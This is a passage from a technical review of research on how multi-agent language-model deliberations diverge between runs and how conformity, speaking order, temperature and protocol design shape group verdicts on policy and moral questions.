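| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 2.5-fold | 13 |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4-fold | 13 |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0-fold | 7 |

Assigning roles increased divergence among copies of one model but reduced it among different models, so diversity does not always add instability. Across the 12 scenarios, the single-model committee without roles usually diverged least.

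These slopes are weaker evidence of amplification than the ones from the reworded scenarios, because a commercial service can introduce new random differences in every round. If each round adds a random change of the same typical size to each run, and the agents don't amplify earlier differences, the distance between runs grows with the square root of the number of rounds. A line fitted to rounds 3 to 20 then has a slope of about 0.05. Two of the four committees have slopes close to that figure. Only the mixed committee without roles clearly exceeds it, but its models come from several companies whose services may vary by different amounts. Whatever its cause, the drift between runs still matters to anyone who relies on the decision.

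The chair, which synthesises the discussion, contributed more to divergence than any other role in the health scenario. Removing it lowered the slope, while removing any other single role had almost no effect or raised it. The chair's effect was in the same direction in all five scenarios tested, though the evidence was strong in only two. Presumably a chance difference in a summary spreads easily because the summary shapes how everyone sees the discussion.

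Cutting the agents' memory from 15 arguments to three lowered the slope in all four scenarios tested, and a memory of one argument lowered it in both scenarios where the researchers tried it. This suggests that differences grow partly because agents keep reusing earlier arguments. A shorter memory makes the deliberation more stable, but it also makes the committee more like a set of independent judges, because an agent can no longer read everything the others have just said. Five agents each speak once per round, so 15 arguments cover three full rounds and three arguments cover less than one.

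### How one word can redirect a discussion

Even at temperature zero, a tiny change in the model's internal calculation can change which token the software picks when two are nearly tied. Suppose an agent in Nora's case has written "The main issue is the", and "promise" is barely more probable than "money" as the next word. If a tiny change makes "money" more probable, the agent writes about the festival ticket instead, and the next agents respond to that.

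In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tested whether such near-ties can change a committee's decision. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B took turns discussing how to finance universal health coverage. After confirming that an unaltered replay matched the original token for token, the researchers altered the model's internal state at a single token. They tried changes of many sizes and directions and checked whether the text differed within the next ten tokens.

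The change altered the text in 604 of 5,120 trials (12%) where the two leading tokens were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one token was the clear winner. Without the two largest sizes of change, the figures were 142 of 3,840 (3.7%) and none of 1,920. Changes designed to narrow the gap between the two leading tokens altered the text in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for changes designed to widen it.

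Many altered words don't change what an agent is arguing. To find out which ones matter, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai selected 15 cases in which a change at a near-tie had altered the text, and let the committee continue to round 20. The later text stayed different in all 15. Preferences or the decision changed in four, and the final decision was different in three of those. All 16 continuations without an alteration reproduced the original discussion exactly.

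The reworded scenarios left open whether a change can spread through discussion, because the altered text stayed in every prompt. In these experiments the disturbance happened once, so later agents could only have picked it up from the discussion. So one changed word can be enough to change a decision when the case, the agents and the speaking order stay the same.

Three out of 15 can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers chose cases in which the text had already changed, and they produced the changes with artificial disturbances that may not resemble the rounding differences on a commercial server. The continuations also cover only one model and one scenario. The researchers acknowledge that they made no comparison with a single agent. An agent writing a long answer alone also reads its own earlier words, so one changed token might redirect it just as easily.

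### Repeated runs on moral cases

All of these committees chose between policies. Such choices depend on forecasts of costs and effects as well as on values, so an agent can change its preference without changing its moral view. Firmer defaults could make verdicts on familiar moral questions more stable than these policy decisions, but a model may have no firm default on a contested dilemma.

The policy discussions were also much longer than most moral debates. Sachdeva and van Nuenen allowed four rounds, over which the distance between runs would grow by 46% at the highest slope in the table and by 9% at the lowest. In debates that short, gradual divergence probably matters less than what the first speakers happen to answer.

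Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran single models three times on the same moral dilemmas. If every dilemma with a changed verdict split two to one, agreement between runs was about 97% for GPT-4.1 and 91% for DeepSeek V3. Discussion could raise it only slightly, although agreement would probably be lower on the most contested dilemmas.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives results for 100 runs per condition at a temperature of 0.7. Four models chose between many people and few, young and old, or people of higher and lower status. All 100 answers matched in 52% of the 576 conditions, ranging from 33% for Mistral Large to 64% for GPT-4o. This test is strict, because a model that gives the same answer 99% of the time would produce 100 matching answers only 37% of the time.

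There is much less data on groups. Keshmirian and colleagues pooled their three runs of each moral discussion to estimate the average shift and did not report how often the runs agreed. Sachdeva and van Nuenen repeated only the solo judgments. GPT-4.1 blamed only the other party in 77%, 76% and 75% of dilemmas in its three solo runs, but its verdicts on individual dilemmas could have changed in opposite directions with little effect on these totals. Its first-round verdict in a debate matched its solo verdict on 85% to 87% of dilemmas, compared with 71% to 78% for Claude and 53% to 54% for Gemini. The mismatches reflect both chance and the effect of the debate instructions, so these percentages do not measure agreement between runs.

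*12 Angry AI Agents* repeated whole discussions in a simulated murder trial, though the jurors were deciding legal guilt and each configuration had only three runs. In most configurations, the prompts told eleven jurors to start with "guilty" and one with "not guilty", and all of these runs ended without a verdict. The only acquittal came from Llama 4 Scout when the jurors formed their own opening views. The assigned votes may therefore explain part of the juries' consistency, but not all of it, because GPT-4o's juries also hung in every run without assigned votes.

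Other studies measure agreement within a group, which doesn't show whether separate groups would converge on the same position. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, had three agents with different stakes in an ethical dilemma debate it and then vote on a moderator's compromise. All three accepted the compromise in 95% of cases in one set of scenarios, but the moderator could write a different compromise in the next run, and the agents might accept that one too. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compared groups with solo runs of the same agents and found that the groups ended with less varied positions in 98 of 108 runs.

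No study published by December 2026 appears to report how often repeated deliberations between language models reach the same verdict on a moral dilemma, together with the same measure for a single model and an independent vote on the same cases. An experiment with ten discussions of each of 100 dilemmas would need 1,000 discussions, less than a thirtieth of the number that Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran. Running ten discussions of each dilemma in each of the six possible speaking orders of three agents would take 6,000, and would separate the effect of order from chance on each dilemma.

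## Large populations of agents and the persistence of early majorities

One agent's random answer matters less in a group of fifty than in a group of three, but a large group can keep an early majority for a very long time, even if its members would otherwise favour the opposite verdict. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, worked out when this happens and tested the prediction on nine models.

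### Fifty agents and a list of opinions

Each group had 50 copies of one model, which chose between two opposing opinions. Most of the 100 pairs of opinions concerned politics or ethics, such as a right to die versus preserving life at all costs, and six were trivial, such as coffee versus tea. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions without its own earlier opinion, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had random names, and the program shuffled the list every time.

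Every agent was therefore in much the same position as the last speaker in a round-robin debate, because it had no verdict of its own to repeat. GPT-4.1 conformed readily in that position in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study.

The balance of opinion, m, is the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose A at different balances, and one formula fitted almost every model and pair:

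P(m) = (1 + tanh(b(m + h))) / 2

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The number b measures conformity, and an agent with b = 0 chooses at random. The number h is the model's bias, which is positive if the model leans towards A. Bias and balance add together, so in a group of 50, a bias of 0.1 has the same effect as two or three agents changing from B to A, and a bias of 0.4 has the same effect as ten agents changing.

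Physicists use this formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to align with the others and with an outside field. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had already fitted the formula, without the bias term, to language models choosing between two arbitrary labels.

### When an early majority can persist

Suppose 50 copies of a model judge Nora's case, with b = 2 and a bias towards "not wrong", but most of them currently answer "wrong". The table shows how likely the next agent is to answer "wrong" too.

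| Share answering "wrong" now | Next agent answers "wrong", bias of 0.1 | Next agent answers "wrong", bias of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 17% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 77% | 50% |
| 80% | 88% | 69% |
| 90% | 94% | 83% |
| 100% | 97% | 92% |

A majority tends to grow if the next agent's chance of joining it is higher than its current share. With a bias of 0.1, the tipping point is about 60%. A "wrong" majority larger than that grows until about 96% of the agents answer "wrong", even though the model leans towards "not wrong". With a bias of 0.4, the chance is below the current share in every row, so the "wrong" majority shrinks and the group returns to "not wrong". The voter model has no tipping point, because an agent's chance of adopting a verdict always equals that verdict's share among the others.

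The general threshold follows from the same comparison. An agent's expected answer, counting A as 1 and B as −1, is tanh(b(m + h)). The balance therefore stays where it is, on average, if

m = tanh(b(m + h))

On a graph, the solutions are the points where the S-shaped curve crosses the diagonal. When the bias is small and b is greater than 1, there are three solutions: a lasting majority for each opinion and a tipping point between them. A larger bias towards A shifts the curve sideways, which brings the tipping point closer to the majority for B. At the threshold, the tipping point and the majority for B merge, and beyond it only the majority for A remains.

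Where they merge, the curve touches the diagonal and has the same slope, which is 1. The slope of the curve at a solution is b(1 − m²), so m = −√(1 − 1/b). Substituting this into the equation for m gives the largest bias that an opposing majority can withstand:

h_c = √(1 − 1/b) − artanh(√(1 − 1/b)) / b

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. For b = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the threshold is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A majority against the group's bias can therefore last if the bias is 0.1, but not if it is 0.4. If b is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the diagonal and no such majority can last.

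A trapped group can escape by chance, but the time this takes rises steeply with its size. Under the fitted rule with b = 2 and a bias of 0.1, a group of five that starts out unanimous for the verdict the model disfavours needs about 160 updates on average, or 32 per agent, before most of its agents favour the other verdict. A group of 50 needs more than two million, or about 45,000 per agent. Moral debates usually last only a few rounds, so even the small group would probably finish on the verdict it started with.

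### Which starting majorities persisted

When groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the outcome depended on how many agents started on each side. From an even split, the groups consistently settled on self-identification. When 35 agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended there and others ended on self-identification. When 45 did, virtually every run stayed with biological sex classification.

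The same model's groups always came to favor renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting balance. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B always came to favor gender self-identification. Whether an early majority can persist therefore depends on both the model and the question. When it can't, the group returns to the model's default, as Wan and colleagues' groups tended to do.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the trapping region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the threshold, De Marzo and colleagues randomly chose 20 pairs for each of the nine models and ran ten groups on each pair, with 95% of the agents starting with the opinion the model was biased against. The formula correctly separated the pairs on which that majority held from those on which it dissolved.

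These percentages depend somewhat on the prompt. Five versions of its introductory text all produced the S-shaped curve, but b and h changed enough that one version could trap a group on a given pair while another would not. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed the same or rose while bias tended to fall, so larger groups may be slightly easier to trap. The 2024 study instead found that conformity fell as groups grew, and that groups of more than about 30 Llama 3 70B agents could no longer reliably agree. The two studies used different models and options, so it isn't clear which pattern is more general.

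The paper calls a majority against the bias "misaligned", which overstates what the experiment shows. Its benchmark is how agents answer when they read an evenly split list, not how they answer alone, and a group that prefers tea despite a bias against it has not adopted worse values. The same agents can stably hold either verdict, and this is the finding that matters for moral questions.

Agreement between runs would not reveal the effect of the starting balance if every run began from the same one. Repeated runs on gender classification would nearly all reach one verdict from an even split, and nearly all reach the opposite verdict if 45 agents started on that side. The runs would disagree with one another only if they started close to the tipping point.

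The experimenters also assigned the starting majorities, and a large group of agents left to themselves would seldom start with a majority against their model's bias. Suppose each of 50 agents first answers independently, with a 60% chance of the verdict its model favours. At least 30 will choose the other verdict in about 0.3% of runs, whereas in a group of five, at least three will do so in 32% of runs. In large groups, a majority against the bias is therefore more likely to come from something the agents share, such as an early speaker they have all read or a set of assigned personas.

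### After the agents that created a majority have left

A majority can also persist after the agents that produced it have left. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, which always supported biological sex classification, to a group of 50 that had settled on gender self-identification. The group adopted the stubborn agents' position and kept it after they had left. On renewable energy, the researchers added 225 stubborn agents in favour of the alternative, but the group returned to its original opinion once these agents had left.

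For the example with b = 2 and a bias of 0.1, the paper's equations imply that 15 stubborn agents are enough to overturn a settled group of 50, but 14 are not. In some cases the paper analyses, the number needed is below 10% of the group.

In a further experiment, the researchers gradually replaced 30 stubborn supporters of one opinion with 30 stubborn supporters of the other, and then reversed the process. The same mix of stubborn agents could produce a majority on either side, depending on the direction of the change. This path dependence arises even though the agents have no memory, because the list of current opinions preserves the effect of agents that are no longer there.

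### Group size and chance

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had earlier studied groups that start with no opinions. Their experiment, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, used a naming game. At each meeting, two agents chosen at random from a group of 24 each pick a name from a list. They gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings, and the prompt never mentions a wider group, yet the whole population settles on one name.

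The name a group settles on can depend on a bias that does not show when an agent answers alone. Llama 3.1 70B chose the letters Q and M about equally often at first, but its groups favoured M. The bias appeared after failed meetings. After failing to match twice, agents that had played M and then Q returned to M in 85% of cases, while agents that had played Q and then M returned to Q in only 45%.

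The researchers also introduced agents that always used the losing name. Depending on the model and the name, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to change an established convention.

Outcomes can depend less on chance in larger groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated the game at many group sizes, using answer probabilities extracted from four models. When GPT-4o agents had to agree on either "White" or "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" was 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% at four increasing group sizes. If every run reached agreement, two runs would end on the same word 53%, 60%, 96% and 100% of the time.

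In small groups, whichever word gained a lead by chance quickly spread to everyone, but in large groups such leads were too small to matter and the agents' shared tendencies determined the outcome. The group size at which every run ended with the same word ranged from two agents to about 10,000, so we can't assume that a committee of five or even fifty is large enough.

Groups could agree perfectly on a word that their members did not prefer individually. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", and larger ones chose it every time. This result applies to groups that start with no established convention. For some pairs of words, the mathematical analysis found that either convention would be stable in a very large population once everyone used it. Increasing a group's size therefore removes the arbitrariness caused by its members'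 random answers, but can make the outcome depend more on where the group starts.

### Low temperature and biased consensus

If random answers can send a small group in the wrong direction, making each agent less random seems sensible. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Okawa (2026) varied the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness. In one task, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommended investments over seven rounds, reading one another's portfolios after each round. In another, six copies of GPT-3.5 judged whether an answer by GPT-3.5 or one by GPT-4 was better.

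At a temperature of 0.1, a modest initial lean became a biased consensus within one or two rounds. The investment advisers concentrated on American assets, and the GPT-3.5 judges favoured answers from their own model. Higher temperatures weakened both biases, increased the judges' agreement with human raters and improved investment returns. The returns cover only about five weeks, so they are weak evidence of better performance.

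Okawa explains the pattern with a formula closely related to De Marzo and colleagues'. In simplified form, the next round's balance is

m(t+1) = tanh((c·m(t) + g) / T) + noise

where c is the total influence of the other agents, g is the bias and T is the temperature. The noise is larger in small groups. Lowering T strengthens conformity and bias by the same factor. Each agent becomes more likely to follow its bias when the others are evenly split, and also more likely to follow the others when they are not.

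In De Marzo and colleagues' notation, a lower temperature raises b and leaves h unchanged. The largest bias that an opposing majority can withstand then rises:

| Conformity b | Largest bias at which an opposing majority can persist |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.61 |

At b = 2, the group with a bias of 0.4 always returns to its favoured verdict. At b = 3, it stays on the other verdict if more than about 84% of the agents start there. The higher b makes each agent's behaviour more predictable, but it also makes the group's verdict depend on its starting majority. If speaking order or a few words in the case description determine that majority, lower randomness makes their effect harder to undo.

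Copies of one model also give more similar opening answers at a low temperature, so repeated runs of the same debate will often agree more. Some of the consensus in Okawa's experiments may have arisen this way, without any conformity. In Okawa's estimates for a task with gender stereotypes, the GPT models had negative conformity, meaning they tended to move away from the others' answers. When such agents agree, it is probably more because they share a default than because they influence one another. In the investment and judging tasks, however, bias grew over the rounds, which suggests that influence mattered there.

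Temperature is also only one source of randomness. For a fixed prompt, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 should make b five times as large, but De Marzo and colleagues found that b hardly changed over that range in the two models they checked. This is probably because every prompt had new random names in a new order, so two lists with the same balance could produce different answers even at a low temperature.

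Mixing models weakened the consensus. Okawa artificially pushed groups of three towards one of two options by varying amounts. In groups that used a single model, the average final balance ranged from about 85% for one option to 75% for the other. In groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, it ranged from 75% for one option to 60% for the other. Mixing temperatures within a group also reduced bias in the investment and judging tasks. However, the majority may change between runs more often in a group whose answers average 60% for one option than in a group at 85%.

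### Arguments, memory and other forms of influence

De Marzo and colleagues' agents exchanged no arguments, chose between two options and had no memory. In Dolan's (2026) *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo calls the set-up "deliberately minimal" and says he expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. Arguments could make it easier or harder. For example, a single dissenter with a good reason might break up a majority that would persist if agents saw only a list of opinions. Memory would make agents harder for an outside majority to sway, but it would also strengthen a majority that they had formed themselves.

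Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, tested newer models that write statements and see their own past opinions. Ten agents, five with personas strongly in favour and five strongly against, discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds, and a questionnaire measured their views after each round. All GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents were still on their assigned side at the end. With Claude Opus 5, only 60% were, although every agent stayed on its side in a control without discussion.

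The control gave different results with less committed personas. Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much without discussion, so their agreement was not a sign of conformity. GPT-4.1 agents moved further apart without discussion, so reading their peers kept their opinions closer together. The strength of conformity therefore varies between current models, even when they can argue and remember. Every group started with evenly balanced opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether an initial majority would have persisted.

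An early majority may also matter less when agents hear from one peer at a time. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026), eight small open models estimated how probable a claim was, read one peer's estimate and revised their own. Simulations of 10,000 agents then applied the measured revisions over 30 rounds. For the two smallest models, groups that began with an average estimate of 30% ended at the same average as groups that began at 70%, because each exchange pushed estimates upwards whatever the peer's estimate was. In four other models, between 17% and 49% of the initial difference remained. Even when a tenth of the agents always held to the true answer, the average moved by at most 15 percentage points, though the group agreed less often.

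Dhayalkar's results probably differ from those of De Marzo and colleagues partly because of what each agent reads. A list of 49 opinions shows every agent the same majority at every step, while a single peer's estimate gives an agent only a small, variable sample. Most debates among a few language models put all the earlier answers into the prompt, so the list is the closer comparison. But Dhayalkar's experiment used factual or uncertain claims rather than moral ones. It also tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters, and larger models might keep an early majority even when they meet in pairs.

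## Changes to the protocol that reduce order effects and conformity

The designer of a discussion decides what each agent reads before it answers, so changing the protocol can reduce the influence of early answers without changing the models. Personality prompts, shorter memories and temperature settings also affect how closely agents follow one another. Most other proposals change who sees which answers, when they see them or how the group decides. Researchers have tested these proposals mainly by measuring accuracy on questions with known answers, and rarely by checking whether a repeated discussion reaches the same verdict.

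### Private first answers

To prevent a first-speaker effect, the program can have every agent answer alone before it reads the other agents' arguments. In Nora's case, B would then answer "not wrong" before it saw A's argument about the broken confidence. This answer matters only if the program counts it or includes it in B's later prompts.

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, tested private drafts in groups of three agents, all running on Llama 3 8B with different expert personas. Normally the first agent proposed an answer, and the researchers noticed that the others often just improved it. When each agent first drafted its own answer before the discussion, accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points (the published accuracies, 58.3% and 62.8%, imply 4.5). A stricter version, in which the agents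 exchanged no messages and saw only the answers from the previous turn, raised accuracy by 7.4 points.

If each agent answers privately before the discussion, the verdict no longer depends on who speaks first, but each agent then has a position to keep. The group's verdict may then depend on which model is least likely to change its answer, as in the synchronous debates that Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran. Chance still affects the verdict, because the private answers vary from run to run.

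### Random order and averaging over orders

Drawing the speaking order at random gives every agent the same chance to speak first. This is enough for a researcher who wants the overall share of "wrong" verdicts across 1,000 dilemmas, but each individual verdict still depends on the order drawn.

Suppose Nora's three agents reach the verdict "wrong" in 70% of the debates that A opens and 20% of those that B or C opens. A opens in two of the six possible orders. The table shows how often two runs of each procedure would give the same verdict, with a coin toss to settle ties.

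| Procedure | Chance of "wrong" | Between-run agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One debate, A always opens | 70% | 58% |
| One debate, B always opens | 20% | 68% |
| One debate in a random order | 37% | 54% |
| Majority of 30 debates in random orders | 7% | 87% |
| Majority of 30 debates, five in each order | 5% | 91% |

A single debate in a random order is less repeatable than one in either fixed order, because randomizing the order adds variation. A fixed order avoids that variation, but the designer's choice of who speaks first then determines which verdict is more likely.

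Averaging over orders means holding debates in every speaking order and taking the majority verdict. Three agents can speak in six orders, so holding five debates in each order takes 30 debates. Most of the improvement in the example comes from holding 30 debates, and balancing the orders adds only four points. A majority vote can't settle an even split between debates or remove a shift that the format causes in every debate.

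Thirty debates among three agents need at least 90 answers, so the fair comparison is an independent vote of 90. Unlike the vote, the debates can show whether the verdict depends on who speaks first, provided that the designer reports the results for each order as well as the total. For example, the agents might reach a verdict in 70% of debates with one opener and 20% with another.

Rotating the speaking order takes three debates instead of the six needed to cover every order. The orders ABC, BCA and CAB put every agent in every position. However, B never speaks directly after C, and who follows whom can matter, since GPT-4.1 changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude. Rotating the opener between rounds of a single debate would do little if most debates end in the first round, as they did when Claude opened. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's three-agent debates already cover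 all six orders once, so taking the majority of the six verdicts on each dilemma would be a first test of averaging without new debates.

### Hidden speaker identity

Agents may give an answer more or less weight because of who gave it. A standard debate prompt labels one answer as the agent's own and the others as its peers'. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed these labels and listed the answers in random order. The same three researchers wrote *Debate or Vote*, and here they extended its model by giving an agent's own answer a weight w_own and a peer's answer a weight w_peer. When an agent disagrees with one peer,

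P(adopts peer's answer) − P(keeps own answer) = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / total

Here b_peer and b_own measure how strongly the agent already believed each answer, and the total is the sum of all its weights after the update. Without labels, an agent has no basis for weighting the two sources differently, so the second difference should be zero. Among copies of one model, the first difference also averages to zero, so the whole gap should disappear.

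When answers were labeled to show which agent gave them, copies of Qwen2.5-32B adopted a peer's answer in 80% of disagreements on medical exam questions and kept their own in 19%. Removing the labels changed those figures to 51% and 49%. Across five models and four benchmarks, labels made agents more deferential to peers in 18 of the 20 model-benchmark combinations.

The direction of the changes is more informative than an even split, which an agent could also produce by tossing a coin. Without labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one 64% less often, but corrected a wrong answer only 15% less often. The groups' accuracy still hardly changed in most tests. Choi and colleagues had expected this because, in their model, anonymity removes a distortion but adds no evidence.

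Anonymity might reduce inertia rather than conformity on moral questions. GPT-4o strongly favoured ratings that carried its own label in Wang and Koch's experiment. In a group of different models, anonymity would also stop agents from favouring peers from their own model family. Soffer and colleagues found that models adopted a unanimous wrong answer in 16.4% of trials when the peers supposedly belonged to their own family, and in 6.9% when they supposedly belonged to another.

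These results concern the effect of who said something, not who said it first. Anonymity should leave most of the first-speaker effect in place, because the second speaker in a round-robin debate has no earlier answer of its own that a label could distinguish from the opener's, and Hu and Qu's models followed assertions that had no speaker.

### Voting in place of consensus

A consensus rule keeps a discussion going until enough agents accept one answer, so it ends soonest if dissenters give way, whereas a vote lets dissenters keep their answers. Kaesberg and colleagues compared three consensus rules with four voting rules on six benchmarks, changing only the decision rule. On average, consensus scored 2.8 percentage points higher on the three knowledge benchmarks, and voting scored 13.2 points higher on the three reasoning benchmarks.

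The larger figure is less impressive because much of it comes from one task. Voting gained 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on StrategyQA. The gain on the mysteries did not recur with the larger Llama 3 70B, and Kaesberg and colleagues attribute it to the small model's failure to follow the prompt under the consensus rules. It is also unclear whether a moral dilemma is more like a test of knowledge or of reasoning.

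The number of rounds is more relevant to order effects. Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average, so many groups settled soon after the first proposal. Voting took 3.38 rounds, because agents could vote only after the third. By then the agents had already influenced one another, and accuracy on StrategyQA fell slightly as the researchers added more rounds before the vote. A final vote removes the pressure to agree at the end, but only the agents' first answers are independent. A program can count both the first answers and the final votes, and the difference shows what the discussion changed.

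When agents could vote for as many answers as they liked, they often voted for all of them, and 59% of groups reached no decision. Agents that reviewed a group's final answer challenged it 10% less often overall, and 60% less often on StrategyQA, if they had read the discussion. A reviewer meant to catch conformity should therefore see the case and the answer but not the transcript.

Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, propose that agents exchange information and then decide separately. They argue that this keeps some diversity and can work better than explicit consensus when circumstances change.

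### Rewriting the question when agents copy

*CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) describes a system that rewrites the question under debate, but only when it detects copying or a stalemate. The agents first answer separately, with an explanation and a confidence score, and then debate. A specially trained copy of GPT-4o rewrites the question if most agents repeat their answers without agreeing, if agents swap answers, or if one adopts another's answer with a nearly identical explanation. The agents then continue the debate. If they still disagree after five rounds, a formula picks an answer based on how many agents hold it, how confident they are and how consistently they have held it.

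One of the six benchmarks, Ethics, consists of short everyday scenarios with an agreed moral label. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini held ordinary debates about these scenarios, the researchers classed 29% of possible interactions as sycophantic. Three GPT agents answered 78 of 100 Ethics questions correctly with the full system, compared with 77 in an ordinary debate with a judge. Three Llama agents gained more, answering 70 correctly with the full system, compared with 60 for the best ordinary Llama methods. Across the benchmarks, sycophancy fell by between 7% and 30%.

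This method doesn't suit contested dilemmas because the rewritten questions can give away the expected answer. In one example, the original question is whether it was ethical to put metal pieces into a washing machine, and the reference answer is "unethical". The system's version asks whether the speaker considered the damage to the machine and whether the act shows negligence. The system learned to write such prompts from questions with known answers, and Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes one correct answer. For Nora's case, it might add a question about broken promises or one about misused money, and the wording of either would decide the verdict. The agents would agree sooner, but the verdict would be arbitrary because of how the question was worded rather than how the discussion went.

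The test for copying is also rough, because an agent that found its peer's argument convincing might well repeat it closely. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) makes the related criticism that the method treats sycophancy as purely harmful, even though being willing to yield also lets agents adopt correct answers from others.

### Mixed models

Using different models in a group mainly helps to correct a default that the agents would otherwise share, which changing the speaking order cannot do. But mixing models can make order effects worse. If the agents are identical copies without roles, swapping two speakers changes only the random draws, so the choice of first speaker matters only when the agents differ. Earlier experiments with mixed groups found weaker consensus and, in some set-ups, more divergence between runs.

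*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates the diversity of 38 models from their repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts. It points out that using models with different providers, architectures or sizes does not ensure that they behave independently. A designer who wants independent moral judges would therefore have to compare the verdicts each model gives alone on a set of dilemmas before choosing among them. In Pitre and colleagues' tests, groups of different models scored 78% on Ethics, the same as the group of GPT agents.

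### Three strategies on contested questions

Most of these remedies come from work on questions with correct answers. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, by contrast, 25 agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or the political direction of a country for ten rounds. All agents in a run used the same small model, either Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B. Each had a role, such as nurse or accountant, and an assigned opinion on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). Twelve agents started on each side and one started neutral. Each agent read what either all the others or about six neighbours wrote, in one of two network layouts, and a separate model rated the opinion in each text.

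Every group had a solo control, in which the same agents answered repeatedly, reading only their own earlier text. The variance of opinions fell from 0.573 to 0.324 in the solo runs and to between 0.075 and 0.165 in the three kinds of group. In 53 of 108 groups, every agent with an opinion ended on the same side. Averaging opinions can't explain this, because the groups started evenly balanced and averaging would have brought them close to neutral.

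The researchers then tried three strategies, each in another 108 runs:

- **Private Anchor** has each agent write a private reply as well as a public one, and tells it to lean on its own view by a stated percentage, between 75% and 95%.
- **Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate** removes names and near-duplicate arguments, brings back recent arguments for a side that has almost vanished, and has each agent answer twice. One prompt lists the arguments in favour first and the other lists those against first. The agent's opinion moves only if both answers move it in the same direction, and then by the smaller amount. An agent that hasn't moved for two rounds has to answer a devil's advocate.
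- **Role-Grounding Reasoning** makes each agent start from a concern of its own role and tells it that the number of supporters is never a reason.

| Strategy | Variance after ten rounds | Runs with more variance than the ordinary discussion | Average round by which variance had halved | Runs classed as consensus or one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 0.113 | – | 2.84 | 53 |
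| Private Anchor (public replies) | 0.179 | 65 of 108 | 3.88 | 46 |
| Order-balanced debate | 0.226 | 84 of 108 | 3.95 | 5 |
| Role grounding | 0.187 | 74 of 108 | 3.64 | 47 |

All three strategies delayed the loss of variety by about one round, but none prevented it. The order-balanced debate did best and almost eliminated one-sided endings. Unlike averaging, its double answer leaves an agent's position unchanged when the two reading orders pull it in opposite directions, so it protects against order effects by making agents less likely to move. The researchers tested the procedure only as a whole, so it is unknown which part helped. The model that rated the opinions also took part in the order-balanced and Private Anchor procedures, so the gains measured for those two are not independent of the rater.

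The researchers recommend collecting judgments before agents interact, partly because 62% to 69% of the groups' total loss occurred by the second round. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because solo agents lost 0.26 over the same step without reading other agents' responses, compared with 0.28 to 0.32 for groups. Only the first prompt asked agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion, which may explain much of the early loss.

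The study also compared random seeds, the numbers that start the software's random draws. For each of 36 combinations of model, topic and network, it ran three seeds and sorted the endings into classes. All three seeds ended in the same class in 8 of the 36 combinations with ordinary discussion, and in 12 to 19 under the strategies. It would be natural to conclude that the strategies made outcomes more repeatable, but the classes do not record outcomes in that sense:

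| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No loss beyond solo | The group kept at least as much variance as its solo control |
| Consensus | All agents held exactly the same opinion |
| One-sided convergence | One side had no agents left |
| Near convergence | The smaller side had between one and six agents |
| Diverse | The smaller side had seven or more |

A group that ends unanimously in favour of protecting abortion and one that ends unanimously in favour of restricting it both count as "consensus". Two groups with the same majority verdict can also fall into different classes. Chance would explain some of the increase in matches, because half of the order-balanced runs ended in near convergence. If the classes were assigned at random at their overall rates, all three seeds would match in about 3 of 36 combinations with ordinary discussion and in 5 or 6 with the order-balanced debate.

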